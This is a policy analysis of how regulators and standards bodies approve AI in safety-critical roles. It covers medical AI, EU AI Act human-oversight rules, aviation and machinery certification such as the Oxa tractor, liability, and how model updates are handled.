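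The commission also proposed that oversight of AI capable of autonomous decisions should "mirror" the way healthcare professionals are assessed, according to HSJ's *Judge advanced AI systems like doctors, says government review*. This is sensible as far as it means supervised practice and responsibility that grows with experience, but passing an assessment is weaker evidence about an AI than about a doctor. An examiner who watches a junior doctor handle 20 patients can assume a great deal about how that doctor will handle the next one, because people share a basic understanding of illness and usually notice when something is strange. The examiner can't assume the same from 20 good answers by an AI. A doctor also remains the same person after passing, while an update can replace the authorised model.

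Public opinion may limit how far the stages of authorisation go. The commission found broad support for AI in healthcare, provided that people meaningfully oversee it. Henrietta Hughes, its deputy chair, said patients want AI that "supports rather than replaces clinicians". A device could be accurate enough to earn full authorisation and still lack the oversight the public wants.

The supervised stage will be most informative if clinicians also examine the patients whom the AI clears. Hospitals will be tempted to stop these checks soon after full authorisation, because cleared patients account for most of the savings, and misses will then be very hard to monitor. In the DERM illustration, the AI clears 589 lesions per 1,000 referrals, and four of them are cancers. If the AI deteriorated and missed eight, a hospital where dermatologists rechecked one cleared lesion in ten would expect to find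 0.8 missed cancers per 1,000 referrals instead of 0.4, and could need many thousands of referrals to notice the change. Matching cleared patients against a national cancer registry would reveal far more missed cancers, but only after other doctors had diagnosed them.

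## Laws, standards and accountability

British law requires a trained person to evaluate every X-ray, so ChestLink could not report alone in a British hospital even with better evidence. Developers in other industries face similar obstacles. Even with a sound safety argument, they may have no standard to assess it against and no legal route to approval.

### What the standards cover

A table of software techniques in the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 marks "artificial intelligence – fault correction" as not recommended at integrity levels 2 to 4. The entry concerns software that uses AI to correct faults while it runs, though people often cite it as a ban on AI in serious safety functions. A developer may still use a technique that is not recommended if they give reasons that persuade the assessor. The rest of the standard is a larger obstacle because it relies on tracing requirements to code.

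In January 2024 the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published a technical report on AI and functional safety, ISO/IEC TR 5469. It sorts AI technology into three classes:

- **Class I:** existing safety standards are enough to assess it.
- **Class II:** existing standards are not enough, but developers can identify extra measures that make up for the gaps.
- **Class III:** nobody has identified sufficient measures.

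The report also separates AI that makes decisions inside a safety function from AI that can only affect safety indirectly. This distinction helps developers and assessors agree on what they are discussing, but a technical report contains no requirements, so nobody can be certified against it. ISO and IEC have been working on a specification, TS 22440, to supply those requirements.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. It adds a life cycle for data and models to the existing car safety standards and calls for manufacturers to provide a safety argument backed by evidence. It does not set an acceptable miss rate for a pedestrian detector. A PAS (publicly available specification) is provisional, and ISO must eventually convert it into a more permanent document or withdraw it.

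In aviation, Europe's EUROCAE and the American body SAE have been writing a joint standard for machine learning, ED-324/ARP6983, since 2019. It is meant to do for machine learning what DO-178C does for conventional software, and it covers models that developers train in advance and then leave unchanged. It was still a draft in 2025. *Innovative approaches to approval and certification* (Contissa, Galli and colleagues, 2024) evaluated 11 approaches to certifying advanced automation in aviation, from the EU AI Act to the US Air Force's testing methods. Applicants therefore have plenty of guidance, but no finished standard for deciding whether an AI is safe enough.

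In the European Union, a manufacturer that follows a "harmonised" standard, one the EU has officially recognised, can presume that its product meets the corresponding legal requirements. Where no such standard exists, the manufacturer has to show for itself that the product meets each requirement. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises machinery makers in this position to base their risk assessments on current technical standards, and to also consider the state of science to limit their liability.

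### Does the EU AI Act require a live supervisor?

The AI Act's main safety duties apply to "high-risk" AI, which includes safety components in many regulated products. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires developers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able, as far as is "appropriate and proportionate", to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it in a safe state.

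Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to intervene, but not that they approve each decision. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026) concludes that the Act does not prohibit fully automated operation, even in critical infrastructure. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues that an overseer need not take part in every decision. The Act does require human confirmation for one technology, remote biometric identification. Two people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. This rule would be unnecessary if Article 14 already required a person to confirm every output.

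The Act is less clear about whether the organisation using an AI system must have anyone oversee it. According to *Human oversight of AI systems*, from the legal commentary In Principle, the Act requires users to follow the supplier's instructions and assign oversight to competent people, but never explicitly requires anyone to oversee the system. Read literally, this would let a user choose to have no oversight. In Principle rejects this reading because the instructions have to include oversight measures and the Act treats oversight as necessary for safety. Its interpretation is more convincing, since a duty to choose competent overseers would mean little if a company could appoint none.

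The Act therefore probably allows an AI to act without a person watching each decision, provided that someone is responsible for overseeing it and can stop it. It is less clear what "effectively" means when an error causes harm in two seconds. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites the Commission's draft guidelines on a related issue, under which adding a person does not take a system out of the high-risk class if that person cannot in fact overturn its output. This would reduce companies' incentive to claim a nominal "human in the loop" when the rules exempt systems with a human role, a problem that *Humanwashing* (2026) describes. By the guidelines' reasoning, a supervisor who can't react in time would not provide effective oversight either. But under Article 14, oversight should also fit the system's autonomy and context, so a court might accept a fast automatic interlock combined with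 a person who reviews the system's performance. No court has had to decide this because the duty does not apply yet.

In July 2026 the European Union adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that postponed the high-risk duties and changed which products they cover directly.

| High-risk AI | How Article 14 applies | From |
|---|---|---|
| Safety components in electricity, gas or water supply | Directly | 2 December 2027 |
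| Medical devices that need outside assessment | Directly | 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery | Through equivalent requirements in machinery law | By 2 August 2028 |
| Aircraft and road vehicles | Lawmakers take it into account when they write rules for the sector | No fixed date |

According to the amendments, the delay occurred because the standards, the guidance and the national authorities that would enforce the duties were all late.

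### Aviation has draft rules for assistants only

Aviation rules only have to take Article 14 into account, so EASA has room to propose an independent system that stands in for the absent human. *In Principle* argues that machines can help a human overseer but cannot replace one. If that is right, applying Article 14 directly to aircraft would rule out EASA's idea.

EASA has not yet turned the idea into a rule. Its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, sets general specifications for AI assurance, human factors and ethics, and covers only systems that assist people or cooperate with them. Public comments closed in March 2026. In September, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal is meant to apply the general specifications to individual areas of aviation.

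Level 3, where the user is remote or absent, appears only in Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which EASA calls a "vector of exploration". To approve a Level 3 system under these plans, EASA would first have to finalise the concept, write specifications for Level 3 and adapt them to a particular use. The industry would also need an accepted way to show that a system meets the specifications, such as a finished ED-324.

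Airlines would also need new operating rules, because the present ones assume a crew. A far more modest proposal than removing both pilots is to have only one at the controls during cruise. In 2025, research for EASA concluded that nobody could yet sufficiently demonstrate that this is as safe as flying with two.

Few developers seem to be pressing for Level 3 in the cockpit. EASA chose ten finalists from 50 entries for an AI competition in September 2026. The three that AVweb describes help flight crews, safety analysts and certification engineers, and the maker of the cockpit system stresses that the pilot still decides. It is unclear from these entries whether developers avoid Level 3 because it has no legal route to approval or because they couldn't produce the evidence anyway.

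### Machinery and the Oxa tractor

EU machinery law is further ahead. The current directive lets manufacturers declare most machines compliant themselves, but a new Machinery Regulation replaces it on 20 January 2027. According to *Oxa autonomous tractor secures EU certification for AI safety* (Browning, 2026), machinery that relies on machine learning for safety functions will then need an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that an EU country has authorised to check products, before it can go on sale.

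The regulation may cover less than this suggests. Its list of products that need outside assessment refers to machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", and much depends on how that phrase is interpreted, according to IoT M2M Council's *EU Agrees Embedded Tech Regulatory Changes*. A manufacturer could argue that a model with fixed parameters no longer evolves and so needs no outside assessment. An authority could answer that the model's behaviour evolved during training. If the manufacturer's reading prevailed, the requirement would not apply to fixed-parameter models, which developers of safety systems usually choose.

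In December 2026, before the new rules applied, the Oxford company Oxa announced that the German testing group TÜV SÜD had certified its driverless terminal tractor, which tows trailers around ports and logistics yards. The assessment covered how the tractor perceives its surroundings, avoids collisions and resists tampering with its software. TÜV SÜD describes the tractor as the first machinery it has certified in which AI performs safety functions.

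The approval is easier to understand given that the tractor can stop and wait for help, that it works at industrial sites where the operator can control who enters, and that a notified body examined one specified configuration. Business Quarter's *British autonomous technology secures EU certification* (2026) adds that each operator still has to assess the risks at its own site. The first tractors are going to a port in Dubai, so the earliest operating experience will come from outside the EU.

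Neither Browning nor Business Quarter reports an error rate, the amount of testing or an integrity level. They also don't say whether a conventional device, such as a laser scanner with simple software, would stop the tractor if the AI missed someone. If it would, the certificate shows that an assessor accepted AI inside conventional safeguards. If the AI is the only means of detecting a person in the tractor's path, TÜV SÜD has accepted an AI that comes much closer to deciding alone, and other developers would want to know what evidence persuaded it.

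Tech.eu's *FERNRIDE becomes first in Europe to earn TÜV SÜD certification* (2025) reported that the German company Fernride had won certification for its tractor and was beginning driverless operation at a port near Tallinn. TÜV SÜD wrote that it had assessed the vehicle's safety and cybersecurity concept, and that this "paves the way" for further steps towards compliance. Assessing a concept shows that the plan is sound, but not that the finished vehicle follows it.

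According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), no harmonised standard under the regulation yet covers AI. The Commission has until August 2028 to introduce machinery requirements that reflect those in the AI Act, including human oversight. For up to 18 months, notified bodies will therefore have to judge learned safety functions against general requirements instead of detailed rules. Manufacturers may use the AI Act's harmonised standards in the meantime, but those are also late.

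### Who answers for a decision nobody made

If a radiographer wrongly clears an X-ray, investigators can ask whether that person was careless. When an AI clears it, no person made the decision, so the law has to hold somebody responsible for the system. Oxa has accepted the manufacturer's responsibility for the whole tractor, including the parts it did not design. In British nuclear plants, the operator remains accountable no matter who built the AI.

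Compensating people for harm is easier than showing in advance that a system is safe. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. A court can sometimes presume the defect if the technology is too complex for the victim to prove it. These rules give manufacturers a financial reason to prevent harm, but do little to help them make a safety case. A company can insure itself against a failure even if it cannot demonstrate how likely that failure is.

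Assigning blame is harder, and having a human supervisor can make it look simpler than it is. After the fatal crash in Tempe, prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber. They charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, although accident investigators had also criticised the company's software and supervision. This is the "liability sink" that Adelard warned ONR about. If nobody had been in the driver's seat, attention would have turned to the company that designed and tested the system.

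Removing the supervisor can also start disputes between organisations over who is responsible for an accident. Suppose a tractor hits a worker in a dark corner of a port. The manufacturer's safety case assumed a minimum level of lighting, but the port had let two lamps fail. The manufacturer can blame the lamps, while the port can say the tractor should have detected the darkness and stopped. They can avoid much of this dispute by agreeing beforehand who maintains and who checks each assumption in the safety case. EASA has not settled the question of responsibility for aviation either, and suggests that authorities ask applicants who remains responsible for a decision under advanced automation.

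### Evidence that suppliers keep to themselves

The organisation accountable for an AI system often can't see the evidence for its safety. Suppose a supplier tells a nuclear operator that its weld-reading AI found every defect in a large test, but won't reveal the training data. The operator can't check whether the test films showed the same welds as the training films, who labelled them, or whether any showed repaired welds. It could run its own test instead, but that test would include far fewer defects and so support a much weaker claim.

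Suppliers have reasons for secrecy. Their training data may be their main advantage over competitors, or it may belong to earlier customers who never agreed to share it. An independent assessor could examine the material in confidence and publish only a conclusion. This works well enough for yes-or-no questions, such as whether any weld appears in both the training and test data.

A dutyholder's own safety case depends on local conditions, so a certificate for the design may not be enough. A port that buys the Oxa tractor receives a certificate that the design meets the legal requirements. To assess its own site, the port may also need to know how far away the tractor can detect a worker crouching beside a trailer in heavy rain. An operator has the most bargaining power before it buys, when it can make access to such results a condition of the contract. A single nuclear plant that wants a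 few licences has less bargaining power than a large airline.

### Finding competent assessors

An assessor judging a learned safety function has to understand the machine, the statistics of rare failures and how training can go wrong. Few people understand all three, and regulators compete with the companies they regulate to hire them. EASA advises aviation authorities to form groups that combine specialists in safety, operations, data, cybersecurity, law and human factors. It also tells them to decide which evidence they can review themselves and which needs an independent assessment.

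The EU's 2026 amendments are meant to match assessors to the technology. For products that the AI Act covers directly, such as medical devices, a notified body will have to apply to assess particular types of AI. Separate codes cover systems that process images and video, systems that process text, and systems that learn from their environment. A body with long experience of pacemakers would therefore not automatically qualify to assess an AI that reads X-rays.

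Until enough notified bodies qualify, existing ones may assess high-risk AI under certain conditions for 18 months from 27 July 2026. That permission ends in January 2028, about six months before the duties for medical devices begin. If many bodies apply late, manufacturers could find few assessors available when they need them. The manufacturer also chooses and pays its notified body, so an assessor who lacks expertise may find it particularly hard to reject a confident client's argument.

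### When an update needs a new approval

Under the usual EU procedure for approving a design, the manufacturer must tell the notified body about any change that could affect whether the product still complies, and the body decides whether to approve the change. The manufacturer therefore has to judge how significant each change is. With conventional software, engineers can trace which functions a change touches, but after retraining a model, they often can't tell how significant the change is until they have tested the new version.

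Security flaws make slow reassessment a more urgent problem. If somebody finds a way to take control of a fleet of tractors, the manufacturer has to correct the software within days, and a long reassessment would leave the fleet either exposed or idle. Keeping the learned model separate from the communications software would help, because the manufacturer could then repair one without changing the other.

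Regulators can also approve some changes in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration lets makers of medical AI submit a plan that describes future changes, how each will be tested and what result the test must show. A maker that stays within the plan does not need a new authorisation. This approach suits changes such as adapting an eye test to a new camera. The plan can't cover a fault that nobody has foreseen, and its tests must be able to reveal unexpected damage elsewhere in the model.

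The AI Act may discourage some improvements, including fixes for known weaknesses. Its high-risk duties will not apply to a design already on sale before they take effect, even to new units, unless the manufacturer changes the design significantly. Oxipit's ChestLink has had European certification since 2022, so the company could keep selling the same design after August 2028 without meeting the new duties, but a substantial improvement would make all of them apply. The exemption prevents hospitals from suddenly losing working equipment.

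### Missing evidence or outdated rules

One explanation for this caution is that the law reflects a lack of safety evidence. Regulators have long approved conventional systems that decide alone, so they have no general objection to machines doing so. British nuclear law is a useful test of this explanation because it sets goals instead of requiring a human supervisor. Adelard still found no suitable way to assure AI in the most serious nuclear roles, so changing the law would do little to help developers in that industry.

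The opposite explanation is that rules written for human operators block systems that would reduce harm. Standards for weld inspection commonly require the people who interpret radiographs to hold a personal qualification, which software cannot obtain however well it performs. Such a rule may also require a radiographer without requiring anyone to measure how many defects that radiographer misses after months of checking an AI's work.

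To tell whether missing evidence or the law is blocking approval, it helps to ask whether better evidence could change the decision. For an AI that flies an airliner alone, both the evidence and the rules are missing, and writing the rules first would not produce the evidence. For a certified chest X-ray reader in Britain, even excellent evidence would not be enough under present law, which requires a person to be involved. Parliament could replace that requirement with a maximum rate of missed disease and a duty to monitor it. Regulators would then have to decide whether results like ChestLink's in Denmark are good enough for British patients.
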